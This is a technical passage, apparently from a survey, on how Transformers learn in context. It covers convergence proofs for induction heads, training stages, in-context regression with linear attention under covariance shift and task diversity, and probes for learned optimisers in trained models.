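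- a first attention layer with one head for each distance in a fixed window, whose attention depends only on distance
- a normalised feedforward network with one coefficient for each small set of distances, which selects the tokens that have to match
- a second attention layer with a single trainable number $a$, which sets how strongly a match attracts attention

With a window of three tokens and sets of at most two distances, this leaves 17 trainable numbers. Chen and colleagues train the feedforward coefficients first, then the first attention layer, then $a$, each by gradient flow with the rest frozen. In the first stage, one set of distances comes to dominate exponentially fast. In the second, the heads concentrate on those distances at a polynomial rate. In the third, $a$ grows, quickly at first and then slowly.

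The result is a generalised induction head, which averages the tokens whose earlier context matches the current one at the selected distances. If all contexts are equally common, training selects the set with the largest value of

$$\log I - m \log K,$$

where $I$ is the χ² mutual information between the set and the next token, $m$ is the number of distances in the set, and $K$ is the number of symbols. With ten symbols, adding a second distance has to raise the mutual information more than tenfold.

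This penalty does not shrink as prompts get longer, so the trained model may ignore a relevant token even when the prompt contains enough data to use it. The theorem guarantees that training converges to the generalised induction head, which is not always the best predictor.

The starting weights also largely determine which distance each first-layer head attends to, so training mainly has to find which heads matter. Each head must already favour its own distance, which Chen and colleagues describe as slightly breaking the symmetry between heads. For three heads and a window of three, however, their condition requires each head to start with at least 98.9% of its attention on that distance. In their experiments, each head started with about 91%.

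The final guarantee is weak at practical lengths. The theorem covers the growth of $a$ up to $\frac{1}{8}\log T$, where a matching position gets $T^{1/8}$ times the weight of a non-matching one. With three symbols, two relevant distances and equally common contexts, about one position in nine matches, so the matches would receive only 41% of the attention in a prompt of a million tokens. In the experiments, $a$ kept growing beyond this value.

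### Stages without a schedule

Both proofs use a hand-chosen schedule for which parts of the model train when. Ordinary training updates all weights at once, but experiments show that it often passes through stages.

Nichani and colleagues trained all the weights of their two-layer model together, and the blocks that became large were the same as in their construction. Edelman and colleagues followed the process more closely, training two-layer attention-only Transformers on Markov chains with two or three symbols and new transition probabilities for each prompt. The models first predicted all symbols equally often, then predicted each symbol by its frequency in the prompt, and after a long plateau switched abruptly to the induction head. In the prompt A B A C A B A, the frequency rule favours A because it makes up four of the seven tokens, even though A has never followed A.

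The frequency rule seems to delay the better solution, the induction head. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains where symbol frequencies carried no information, the models learned the induction head faster, even when tested on the original chains. Models trained on sequences where each token depends on the previous two went through one more stage, using statistics of single tokens, then pairs, then triples.

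These stages come in a different order from those in Nichani and colleagues' proof. Edelman and colleagues also analysed a minimal model without softmax, in which both layers start uniform. After one gradient step, the second layer already leans towards matching equal symbols, while the first layer mostly favours the current token. The previous token gets the largest weight in the first layer only after the second step.

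The two results fit together because the first layer's gradient depends on the second layer. In Nichani and colleagues' model, $G$ starts at a small multiple $\beta_0$ of the identity, so the second layer already compares symbols correctly, but weakly. The first layer's gradient is proportional to $\beta_0$ and would be zero if $G$ started at zero. If the second layer's attention is uniform, it treats all copied tokens as equally good matches, so the first layer's gradient doesn't yet favor copying from any particular position. The second layer can still learn when the first layer's attention is uniform, because an average over all earlier tokens includes the previous one.

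Edelman and colleagues' convergence proof also uses a schedule. The model reaches the induction head in two gradient steps, but the second step uses chains chosen to be more informative about the right position.

Muşat and colleagues study a setup closer to ordinary training. Their two-layer softmax model learns to predict a queried item's label, and all its weights start at zero and train together on the population loss. If the data are distributed the same way in every direction, symmetry confines training to 19 dimensions, however many weights the model has. In experiments, only three of these grew large, one in each attention layer and one in the output layer.

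To analyse how long training takes, Muşat and colleagues train only these three numbers. When all three are zero, only the output weight has a nonzero gradient. The second layer's weight can start to grow only after the output weight has moved, and the first layer's only after both have moved. They prove that the three always emerge in a fixed order and that the total time grows with the square of the prompt length. The proof shows that the stages arise by themselves, but it assumes that the other 16 dimensions do not matter, which was found by experiment.

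In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) extend the symmetry argument to any number of layers and to tasks that chain several lookups. They prove that training that starts in a small space of interpretable weights stays there. They observed, but did not prove, that training from other starting points moves towards this space. When several circuits could solve a task, the starting weights determined which one the model learned.

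### How identical heads separate

Chen and colleagues assigned each head a distance in advance, so the heads did not have to learn how to divide the work. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) studied how heads learn this division during training. They trained a single layer with three heads on sequences where the next token depends on the previous twelve tokens, which form three groups of four with decreasing influence. The rules are the same in every sequence, so this task tests how attention patterns form but not in-context learning.

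All three heads first focused on the most influential group. After about 300 steps, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head focused on a different group. When the attention weights of all heads started at exactly zero, the heads stayed identical and the model learned only the first group. Small random differences were enough to separate them. With less training data, the model completed fewer stages.

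Yüksel and colleagues prove that learning happens in stages for a simplified regression version of this task. The stages arise without a set schedule, but they depend on the data. When all three groups had equal influence, the model learned one group first, then the other two together.

*Focus and Dilution* explains another delay in one-layer models. When the weights are near zero, changing the attention weights has almost no effect on the loss because the embeddings and output weights carry too little signal. The embeddings therefore align first in a direction set by how often each token occurs. Attention then focuses on the most frequent token, and later changes in the embeddings spread it out again. The same cycle appeared in models trained on WikiText and TinyStories, two collections of English text.

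Large language models also acquire induction heads abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that Olsson and colleagues saw them form between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, together with a sharp improvement in in-context learning. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found no matching change in the training data. Influential examples were spread evenly over training, and examples from other periods worked just as well during the transition. We would expect this if the weights slowly leave a saddle, but it does not prove that they do. The circuit also keeps changing after it forms. In three models with about a billion parameters, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that some of the strongest early induction heads later stopped acting as induction heads and others took over.

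### Why these proofs do not cover multi-step regression

Training the first layer separately works for the induction head because that layer's task hardly depends on how far the second layer has developed. Once the second layer compares symbols even weakly, the parent is the right position for the first layer to copy, and this stays true as the comparison sharpens. In multi-step regression, by contrast, the best step for one layer depends on all the others, which is why training the layers one at a time missed the exact solution in the earlier example with two eigenvalues.

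Regression also requires more precision than finding a parent. To find a parent, the gradient only has to increase the correct position's attention score more than any other, even if the sizes of the increases are slightly off. As that position's lead grows, softmax gives it almost all the attention. In regression, a step size or preconditioner has to reach a particular value, and linear attention does not round an approximate value to the correct one.

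The proofs address a preliminary step of in-context regression. If inputs and labels are separate tokens, an early layer has to pair each label with its input before the gradient steps begin. Nichani and colleagues' theorem covers this kind of pairing for a finite set of symbols with noisy labels, but not for real-valued inputs.

The closest parallel to the gradient steps is the separation of identical heads. Regression layers with equal step sizes can get stuck at a saddle in much the same way, and small differences between them let them escape. But Yüksel and colleagues' analysis of heads does not apply directly to layers, because heads in one layer add their outputs, while successive regression layers each multiply the remaining error by a factor.

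## How the training prompts decide which algorithm is learned

A trained induction head keeps working on transition probabilities that never occurred in training, but trained regression layers are often less general. The convergence theorem for one layer of linear attention shows that gradient flow reaches the lowest population loss, but this loss is an average over the training prompts. If all those prompts have something in common, the weights that minimize the loss can rely on it.

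### When the input covariance changes

After training on long prompts whose inputs have covariance $\Lambda$, the layer's preconditioner is close to $\Lambda^{-1}$. On a new long prompt with input covariance $\Lambda'$, it predicts

$$\hat y = x_q^\top \Lambda^{-1} \Lambda' w.$$

If $\Lambda' = \Lambda$, the two matrices cancel and the prediction is correct. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett point out that this holds even if the query comes from a different distribution than the examples. But if the covariance of the examples changes, the matrices no longer cancel. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) adds that linear attention is also sensitive to a shift in the mean of the inputs, unless the model centres them first.

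An obvious remedy is to vary the covariance during training. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett draw a new diagonal covariance for each prompt, with independent entries, and prove that gradient flow from a similar start again converges to a global minimiser. On long prompts, the learned preconditioner is diagonal, and its entry for a coordinate with random variance $\lambda$ is

$$a = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3]}.$$

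If the variances follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, then $a = 2/6 = 1/3$. The layer's prediction is then correct in directions with variance 3, but only one third of the correct size in directions with variance 1, the average. The value of $a$ is this low because overshooting in high-variance directions adds the most to the squared error. However long the prompts are, the error stays at one third of the error from always predicting zero.

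Training has found the best available weights here, but no fixed matrix can invert every covariance. The two theorems concern the same layer and differ mainly in the training prompts, yet the trained layer solves regression on long prompts in only one case. We can therefore tell what a model learns from a convergence theorem only if the theorem specifies the prompt distribution.

Larger models handle changes in the covariance better. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett trained GPT-2-style Transformers with $d = 20$, using either a fixed identity covariance or random covariances with exponential variances. The models trained on the fixed covariance still worked on random ones, but failed when the variances were four or nine times larger. Training on random covariances helped, though these models still did worse than least squares when the variances were nine times larger. All the models also made much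 larger errors on prompts longer than those in training, perhaps because training had never updated the encodings for the later positions.

### Three kinds of prompts and the value of depth

Bordelon and colleagues compare three training distributions for looped linear attention, with results that they extend to separate layers starting from equal weights:

| Training inputs | Preconditioner learned on long prompts | Benefit of depth on very long prompts |
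|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated, equal variances | identity | none |
| One fixed covariance | inverse covariance | none |
| Covariance randomly rotated for each prompt | multiple of the identity | error falls as a power of $L$ |

With uncorrelated inputs, training from zero only adjusts a number $\gamma$, and the model takes $L$ gradient steps of size $\gamma/L$. Gradient flow follows

$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} = \mathbb{E}_\lambda\Big[\lambda\Big(1 - \frac{\gamma\lambda}{L}\Big)^{2L-1}\Big],$$

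where $\lambda$ is a random eigenvalue of the prompt's own covariance. This leads to the best shared step size.

For one layer, when $n$ and $d$ are both large, the earlier formulas give a best step size of $\gamma = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$, where $\alpha = n/d$ is the number of examples per dimension. The error relative to always answering zero is $1/(1+\alpha)$. Bordelon and colleagues print this error as $1/(1+\alpha)^2$, which equals $(1-\gamma)^2$, the squared distance between the learned preconditioner and the identity. This is the model's error only on infinitely long test prompts. With four examples per dimension, the correct value is 0.2 and the printed formula gives 0.04.

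The finding that depth brings no benefit also holds only in the limit of infinitely long prompts, where even one layer has zero error. At finite lengths, deeper models need far fewer examples. For large $n$ and $d$, one layer needs 99 examples per dimension to reach a relative error of 1%, while two layers with equal steps need about 13.

With one fixed covariance, the preconditioner learns a separate value $\gamma_k$ for each direction. If the inputs have variance $\lambda_k$ in direction $k$ and the weight vector has variance $\omega_k$, training on long prompts follows

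$$\frac{d\gamma_k}{dt} = \omega_k \lambda_k^2 \Big(1 - \frac{\lambda_k\gamma_k}{L}\Big)^{2L-1}.$$

Each step size $\gamma_k/L$ approaches $1/\lambda_k$. This takes time proportional to $1/(\omega_k\lambda_k^3)$, so for equal $\omega_k$, a direction with half the variance takes eight times as long to learn.

The trained model depends on the training covariance $\Lambda$. On prompts with covariance $\Lambda'$, each layer multiplies the error of the estimate by $I - \Lambda^{-1}\Lambda'$. If two directions have variances 1 and 0.1 in training and the test prompts swap them, the error in one direction grows by a factor of 9 in every layer. With the same variances, a rotation of about 15 degrees is enough to make the error eventually grow with depth. In experiments by Bordelon and colleagues, rotating the test covariance away from the training covariance increased the error at every depth they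 tried.

Random rotations during training remove this dependence, because no direction is special across prompts. Training then has a single $\gamma$ for all directions, which follows the average of the previous equation:

$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \omega_k\lambda_k^2\Big(1 - \frac{\gamma\lambda_k}{L}\Big)^{2L-1}.$$

The model now runs plain gradient descent, which uses the same step size in every direction. If the step size is much larger than $1/\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest variance, the error grows in the direction with that variance. With a step size of about $1/\lambda_1$, $L$ steps reduce the squared error in direction $k$, which has variance $\lambda_k$, to roughly $e^{-2L\lambda_k/\lambda_1}$ of its original size. So only directions with variance above about $\lambda_1/L$ are learned well.

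This cutoff explains the power law for depth mentioned earlier. Suppose $\lambda_k$ falls like $k^{-\nu}$, and the share of the signal beyond direction $k$ falls like $k^{-\nu\beta}$. The model learns about the first $L^{1/\nu}$ directions, which leaves an error of order $L^{-\beta}$. Bordelon and colleagues combine this with similar laws for training time $t$, prompt length $n$ and width $m$, the number of input features the model can use:

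$$\text{error} \approx c_t\, t^{-\beta/(2+\beta)} + c_m\, m^{-\nu\beta} + c_L L^{-\beta} + c_n\, n^{-\nu\beta}.$$

Increasing width or depth alone eventually stops helping, and the best depth for a given amount of computation grows like $m^\nu$. For $\beta = 1$, reducing the first term tenfold takes 1,000 times as much training. If the input, key, query and value matrices train separately, the exponent changes to $5\beta/(5\beta+2)$, and the same reduction takes about 25 times as much training.

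Depth also helps with the exponential variances that defeat a single layer. On long prompts, the earlier polynomial argument gives a lowest error of

$$\frac{2}{(L+1)(L+2)}$$

for $L$ separate step sizes, relative to always answering zero. This is 1/3 for one layer, as in the theorem, and about 0.015 for ten.

Rotated prompts lead to gradient descent only if the architecture can't implement a better algorithm. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared linear and softmax attention on such prompts, idealising very long prompts by letting the query match one of the examples exactly. The linear model improved with depth at a rate that depended on the input variances, but a single softmax layer reached zero error by copying the matching example's label. This lookup would be impractical for high-dimensional inputs that never repeat,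 because with 20 uncorrelated dimensions, a prompt needs about five million examples to expect one within 30 degrees of the query.

Peng and colleagues also tested a harder task, averaging the labels of the two most similar examples. Linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers, while the reducible part of the softmax model's error fell roughly as $1/L$ with the number of layers $L$ for every input distribution tested. In their simplified model, each softmax layer makes a prediction from the same unchanged prompt, and the output is the average of these predictions. Depth reduces the error there by averaging out differences between layers, not by adding steps to an iterative algorithm.

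### Covariances of very different sizes

In a follow-up to their work on looped models, *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) study how many layers a model needs to handle every prompt covariance with eigenvalues between 1 and $\kappa$. If the layers change only the labels, the model needs at least on the order of $\sqrt\kappa$ layers, whatever its weights. With fewer, its prediction on some prompt is off by at least half the correct value. If the layers can also change the inputs, the lower bound is of order $\log\kappa$. Chebyshev iteration, which is gradient descent with the best unequal steps, matches the first bound, and Newton's method matches the second.

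The differences are large when $\kappa$ is large. Standard formulas give the following numbers of steps to reduce the squared error to 1% in every direction:

| $\kappa$ | Equal gradient steps | Best unequal gradient steps | Newton steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | 116 | 15 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 11,513 | 150 | 14 |

These numbers describe what a model can represent, and training for the lowest loss may lead to a different solution. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that for some training distributions, a multi-layer model can have zero population loss and still fail badly after a tiny change in the distribution. The error can grow with the depth $L$ like $9^L$.

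A small example, not taken from the paper, shows how this happens. Suppose each training prompt has covariance $sI$, where $s$ is 1, 1.5, 2 or 20 with equal probability. A four-layer model can use the step sizes 1, 2/3, 1/2 and 1/20, so that each layer removes all the error for one value of $s$. The training loss is then zero. On a prompt with $s = 8$, the remaining error is

$$(1-8)\left(1-\tfrac{16}{3}\right)(1-4)\left(1-\tfrac{2}{5}\right) \approx -55$$

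times the original, so the squared error is about 3,000 times that of always answering zero. If only one test prompt in 1,000 has $s = 8$, the model does worse on average than always answering zero.

The theorem shows only that some global minimiser fails in this way, but in this example every global minimiser does, even if the layers have full matrices as preconditioners. This is because the remaining error is a polynomial in $s$ of degree at most four that equals the identity at $s = 0$ and vanishes at the four training values, and only one polynomial satisfies these conditions.

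A looped model cannot fit the four values separately. With four loops, its best step size is about 0.085, which leaves a relative error of 0.28 on the training prompts but only 0.0001 at $s = 8$. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that the best looped model is robust in this sense if large eigenvalues occur often enough in every direction during training. The test eigenvalues must lie in a slightly narrower range than the training ones, and the error is small only with enough loops.

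They also tested this with $d = 10$, $n = 20$ and two, five or nine training covariances spread between 1 and 8 times the identity. When the test covariances differed slightly from the training ones, the looped models did better in all three cases. The gap was largest with only two training covariances.

### Recalling old tasks or solving new ones

So far, every prompt had a new weight vector $w$. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, instead drew $w$ from a fixed list of $M$ vectors, or tasks. The best rule for the training prompts is then to recall the tasks and work out which one fits the examples. It uses the weighted average

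$$\hat w = \sum_{j=1}^M q_j\, w^{(j)}, \qquad q_j \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \big(y_i - x_i^\top w^{(j)}\big)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise. For new Gaussian weight vectors, the best rule is ridge regression.

The experiment used an 8-layer GPT-2-style Transformer with $d = 8$, up to 16 examples and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the model closely followed the recall rule and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Training longer on the same tasks brought the model closer to recall below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), and closer to ridge regression above it.

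This result separates claim 2 from claim 5, because the model learned the general algorithm without reaching the lowest training loss. Above the threshold, it solved new tasks almost as well as ridge regression, but the recall rule still had a lower training loss. Imprecise memory does not fully explain this, because the model beat a version of the recall rule that blurs each stored task by the best possible amount.

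The result need not conflict with that of Garg and colleagues, whose model generalised well after training on only 10,000 weight vectors in 20 dimensions. The threshold marks whether further training moves the model towards recall or away from it, not when the model begins to solve new tasks. Their model trained on only 32 million prompts, compared with at least 128 million here, so its training may have ended before it came to rely mainly on recall.

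Raventós and colleagues observed such a reversal in a smaller model. With fewer tasks than its threshold, the model first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it. The time before it turned away grew with the number of tasks $M$, roughly in proportion to $M^{0.47}$. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) similarly reports that memorising takes longer as the number of tasks grows, while the general circuit forms at about the same time regardless. It also reports a second threshold, probably set by how many tasks the model can store.

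Longer training should raise the first threshold, by about 19-fold for four times as much training if the law $M^{0.47}$ held throughout. Raventós and colleagues trained the smaller model four times as long and saw no change in its threshold, which fits a limit on storage better. Larger embeddings or more layers also raised the smaller model's threshold, while weight decay lowered the main model's.

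In larger versions of the experiment, the threshold was about $2^{15}$ tasks for $d = 16$ and $2^{16}$ for $d = 32$. The threshold is roughly 2,000 tasks per dimension in all three cases, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space of weight vectors grows exponentially with $d$.

### What one linear layer remembers about its tasks

A single linear layer cannot recall individual tasks in this way. With $b = c = 0$ as before, its population loss depends on the tasks only through their average $S = \mathbb{E}[ww^\top]$. For uncorrelated inputs with unit variance, the best step size along an eigenvector of $S$ with eigenvalue $s$ is

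$$\frac{s}{\left(1 + \frac1n\right)s + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(S)}{n}}.$$

If the training tasks never vary in some direction, then $s = 0$ and the layer ignores that direction in new tasks. This always happens for some directions when there are fewer tasks than dimensions. With many times more tasks than dimensions, $S$ is close to a multiple of the identity and the layer learns the ordinary gradient step. This layer therefore needs a modest multiple of $d$ tasks to learn that step.

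*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) analyses the transition from memorisation to generalisation in one layer of linear attention as the number of tasks per dimension grows. The analysis applies in the limit of high dimensions. In this kind of limit, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the prompt length and the number of tasks grow in proportion to the dimension $d$, and the number of prompts in proportion to $d^2$. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) finds a similar transition for labels that depend nonlinearly on $w^\top x$. With 24 dimensions, raising the number of tasks from 24 to 192 narrowed the performance gap between old and new tasks.

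The number of prompts needed also depends on how many queries each prompt contains. With one query per prompt, Bai and Huang's linear layer needed about $d^2$ prompts to determine its $d^2$ weights. Bordelon and colleagues show that about $d$ prompts are enough if each contains a number of queries proportional to $d$.

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* proves that one linear layer generalises to new tasks within the span of its training tasks, even in regions where no training task lies, but not to tasks outside that span. According to the formula for the step size, two training tasks along different axes give the layer a useful step in both directions, so it can also handle any combination of the two. This helps explain why, in experiments such as those in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), models trained on only part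 of the task space also solve tasks outside that part.

The first of these two papers also finds that mixing task families that share some directions speeds up training. The layer learns the shared directions first and the others soon afterwards. Suppose two families each vary in eight directions, four of which they share, and each has a total variance of 1. Across the mixture, each shared direction has variance 1/8, compared with 1/12 if the variance were spread evenly over all 12 directions. For this layer, the speed-up comes from the uneven variances, and a single Gaussian distribution with the same covariance would produce the same speed-up.

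The number of tasks also determines what a convergence theorem would prove. If the list of tasks is finite and the Transformer can store them all, the recall rule has the lowest population loss, so convergence to a global minimiser would mean convergence to recall. The regression theorems avoid this because they assume a new $w$ is drawn for every prompt. To explain the general algorithm that Raventós and colleagues observed, a theorem would have to show why training approaches ridge regression even though other weights have a lower loss.

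## What experiments find inside trained Transformers

The convergence theorems mostly concern gradient flow on simplified models. Researchers test claim 4, that ordinary training also reaches the algorithm, by training a model with a practical optimiser and comparing it with a known algorithm. They can compare predictions, weights or activations.

### One trained layer and one gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues trained one layer of linear attention with Adam on regression prompts with ten examples in ten dimensions. For comparison, they took the same layer with the hand-made weights described earlier and the step size that worked best on 10,000 prompts. On 10,000 validation prompts, they measured:

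- the distance between the two layers' predictions
- the cosine similarity between the gradients of the two predictions with respect to the query
- the distance between those gradients

A linear predictor $\hat w^\top x_q$ has gradient $\hat w$, so the last two measures compare the weight vectors that the layers infer from the prompt. The agreement was almost perfect.

Different weights can give similar predictions, so they also compared the weights themselves. After correcting for the scale factor that can shift between $P$ and $Q$, they averaged the trained and hand-made weights, and the averaged layer had the same loss as both. This test is demanding because the average of two good solutions is often poor. In the earlier two-layer example, the average of two perfect solutions did worse than a single layer.

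The trained layer and gradient descent also got worse at the same rate on larger inputs, and both diverged quickly when applied repeatedly. When von Oswald and colleagues shrank every update to 75% of its size, both improved steadily for 50 steps. A layer trained on only 128 fixed prompts did not match gradient descent, but a few thousand prompts were enough for nearly perfect agreement.

This is strong evidence for claim 4, though it comes from the setting where theory is also strongest. A gradient step is the best that one linear layer can do on such prompts, so the experiment mainly shows that Adam finds the minimiser from small random weights. Some runs made almost no progress for a long time before the loss suddenly dropped, as expected near a saddle point. Adding a second attention head removed these delays.

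### Deeper models correct for curvature

Models with several linear layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Early in training their predictions resembled gradient descent, but later they came much closer to GD++, the method described earlier that also changes the inputs in each layer. With strength $\gamma$, this change turns an eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $XX^\top$ into

$$\lambda(1 - \gamma\lambda)^2,$$

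which can bring the eigenvalues closer together. In one experiment with 25 examples per prompt, the eigenvalues ranged from about 0.1 to 7.7, and the trained model used $\gamma \approx 0.1$. By the formula, one such change lowers the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue from about 80 to at most 16.

For a looped two-layer model, GD++ reproduced the predictions with two tuned numbers, a step size and a $\gamma$, and averaging the weights worked again. A model with five separate layers needed ten numbers, two for each layer. The predictions still matched almost perfectly, but averaging the weights raised the loss. Von Oswald and colleagues suspect that scale factors can shift between layers in ways their correction missed. The evidence that separate layers run GD++ therefore comes more from the model's predictions than from its weights.

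Standard components further weakened the match with gradient descent. A single softmax head could not match one gradient step. Two heads came close, and their trained weights showed the same cancellation between opposite heads that the construction uses to approximate linear attention. When inputs and labels were in separate tokens, a two-layer model reached the loss of one gradient step rather than two. The first layer's output became sensitive to the neighbouring token shortly before the model's loss dropped, which suggests that this layer learned to pair inputs with labels.

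### Newton's method as a rival description

Fu and colleagues examined a model closer to those used in practice, the 12-layer softmax Transformer of Garg and colleagues with $d = 20$ and up to 40 examples. To see what each layer had computed, they froze the model and trained a new linear readout on that layer's output. They then looked for the number of steps at which a known algorithm best matched the layer's predictions.

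One measure is the cosine similarity between the errors of the two methods. Another compares weight vectors fitted to each method's predictions on many queries. By both measures, each layer from the third to the ninth added the equivalent of about three iterations of Newton's method. The number of gradient steps needed to match a layer grew exponentially with depth, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. The last few layers essentially computed least squares.

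They also trained on prompts with variance 100 in half the directions and 1 in the other half, with a new random rotation for each prompt. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, but the 12-layer model still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as on uncorrelated inputs.

These results count against plain gradient descent with equal steps, but they do not single out Newton's method, because BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive gradients, showed the same linear trend. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the model approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses curvature.

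GD++ could also be this fast. After $k$ steps, the gradient descent estimate is a polynomial of degree about $k$ in the prompt's covariance, while the Newton estimate has degree about $2^k$. Each GD++ layer replaces each eigenvalue of the covariance with a cubic function of it, so $k$ layers can reach a degree of about $3^k$. The algorithms found in linear and softmax models may therefore be related, despite their different names.

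Gradient steps could also explain high final accuracy. By the earlier formula for the best unequal gradient steps, 12 steps with two examples per dimension could reduce the relative error to about 0.0001, lower than the 0.0006 that Garg and colleagues' model reached. The progress from layer to layer and the prompts with very unequal variances are more informative, because gradient steps on unchanged inputs explain them less easily.

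### Why matching predictions can mislead

Algorithms that solve a problem well must agree on the answer. For uncorrelated Gaussian inputs, the weight vector after one gradient step has a cosine similarity with the exact solution of roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (d+1)/n}}.$$

With $d = 20$, the cosine similarity between one gradient step and least squares is 0.81 for 40 examples and 0.99 for 1,000, so on long prompts a similarity of 0.99 cannot distinguish the two. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so it would not detect a step size that is wrong by a factor of two. Better tests measure distances between predictions, compare errors or use unusual prompts.

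Researchers can also look for an algorithm's intermediate results with a linear probe, which is a linear function trained to predict some quantity from a layer's output. If the probe is accurate on new prompts, the quantity is available in that layer, but later layers may not use it. The retrained readouts of Fu and colleagues have the same limitation.

We can test whether later layers use a layer's activations, the numbers it passes on, by changing them. In the hand-made construction's example with labels 2 and −1, the first layer leaves residuals of 1 and −0.5, and the model predicts 0.75 after two layers. If we set the first residual to zero before the second layer, the prediction should become 0.25. If a trained model behaved this way on many prompts, it would be using the residuals as gradient descent does, but if its predictions did not change, the residuals would only be a by-product.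 Von Oswald and colleagues' averaging test changes weights instead, and it worked only for the simplest models.

### Learned optimisers from next-token prediction

Regression prompts train a model directly to learn from examples, whereas language models learn to predict the next token. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, looked for learned optimisers in models trained on next-token prediction. Their simplest sequences follow $s_{t+1} = W s_t$, with a new matrix $W$ for each sequence. To predict the next vector, a model can estimate $W$ by minimising

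$$\frac12 \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \lVert s_{i+1} - \Phi s_i \rVert^2$$

over matrices $\Phi$. They call a procedure that does this inside a trained model a mesa-optimiser.

In a seven-layer softmax Transformer, the first layer attended almost only to the current and previous tokens, and probes could read the previous token from its output almost perfectly. This layer builds the pairs $(s_i, s_{i+1})$ that the later layers need, much like the first layer of an induction head. When the model saw only part of the system's state, the first layer's output contained several past tokens. This fits the theory, because one observation is then not enough to predict the next.

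The later the layer, the more accurately probes recovered both the next token and the current input multiplied by a regularised inverse covariance. An algorithm that improves its estimate while correcting for curvature would produce both trends. The model's error also closely followed that of seven steps of a hand-built algorithm of this kind. Von Oswald and colleagues had tuned that algorithm for low error, not for similarity to the Transformer, which makes the match more convincing.

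Another experiment replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate its outputs. With enough input dimensions, replacing any layer after the first hardly changed the loss. Those layers therefore worked almost linearly, which is evidence against the nearest-match lookup that a full induction head performs.

When given ordinary regression prompts, the sequence models improved with more examples, though not optimally. Their first layer pairs all neighbouring tokens, so it pairs each input with its label but also each label with the next, unrelated input. These false pairs explain why the error briefly rose before it fell.

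### A convergence theorem and its condition on the data

In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied theoretically whether training must find such an optimiser. They proved that training converges for one layer of linear attention on sequences $x_{t+1} = W x_t$, where $W$ is diagonal with complex entries of absolute value 1, so each coordinate keeps its size and rotates in the complex plane. Every token already contains the current and previous vectors, so the layer doesn't have to learn to pair them.

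Training starts with multiples $a$ and $b$ of the identity in the two relevant blocks and zeros elsewhere. For the first data vector $x_1$, the average of a product of powers of up to four different coordinates must be zero whenever one coordinate appears only to the first power. The fourth and sixth moments must also be finite and the same for every coordinate. Independent coordinates with mean zero and a common distribution satisfy both conditions. The gradients outside the two diagonals then vanish, and the loss takes the same form as in the earlier two-weight example, with its minimum at a fixed product $ab$. As in that example, training that starts with $a = -b$ leads to the saddle at zero instead.

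The trained layer takes one gradient step on the least-squares problem above. For long sequences, its step size approaches

$$ab = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x_{1j}^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x_{1j}^6]}.$$

But even when the layer learns the algorithm, it does not solve the task. On a long sequence, it multiplies the correct prediction for coordinate $j$ by $ab\,x_{1j}^2$. If $x_1$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, then $ab = 1/(5\sigma^2)$, and this factor is one fifth on average. Longer sequences don't help, because each coordinate only rotates and so keeps the initial size that determines the factor. By a short calculation from these formulas, the squared error stays at 40% of the error from always predicting zero.

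As in regression with random variances, the cause is that one fixed step size cannot suit every sequence. Here $x_{1j}^2$ acts as the variance $\lambda$, and the step size is again $\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]/\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3]$. The layer does predict correctly if $x_1$ has a single nonzero coordinate whose magnitude is the same in every sequence.

Zheng and colleagues also prove that the result can fail when the data condition does not hold. If $x_1$ is always the vector of ones, training does not converge to a plain gradient step. In simulations, the two blocks became dense matrices with strong diagonals, which suggests some form of preconditioned gradient descent. With Gaussian first vectors and random starting weights, the blocks were still diagonal, but their entries differed between coordinates.

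### The dispute over language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that pretrained language models learn in context by an implicit form of finetuning. Without softmax, the attention of a query vector $q$ to the example tokens $x_i'$ adds

$$\sum_i (W_V x_i')(W_K x_i')^\top q$$

to the layer's output. This has the same effect as adding a matrix to the layer's weights, and a gradient step on a linear layer also adds a sum of such products. But in a real gradient step, one factor of each product is an error signal from a loss. Dai and colleagues assign that role to $W_V x_i'$ by analogy and do not derive a loss that would produce it. Dherin and colleagues' point about arbitrary weight changes applies here too.

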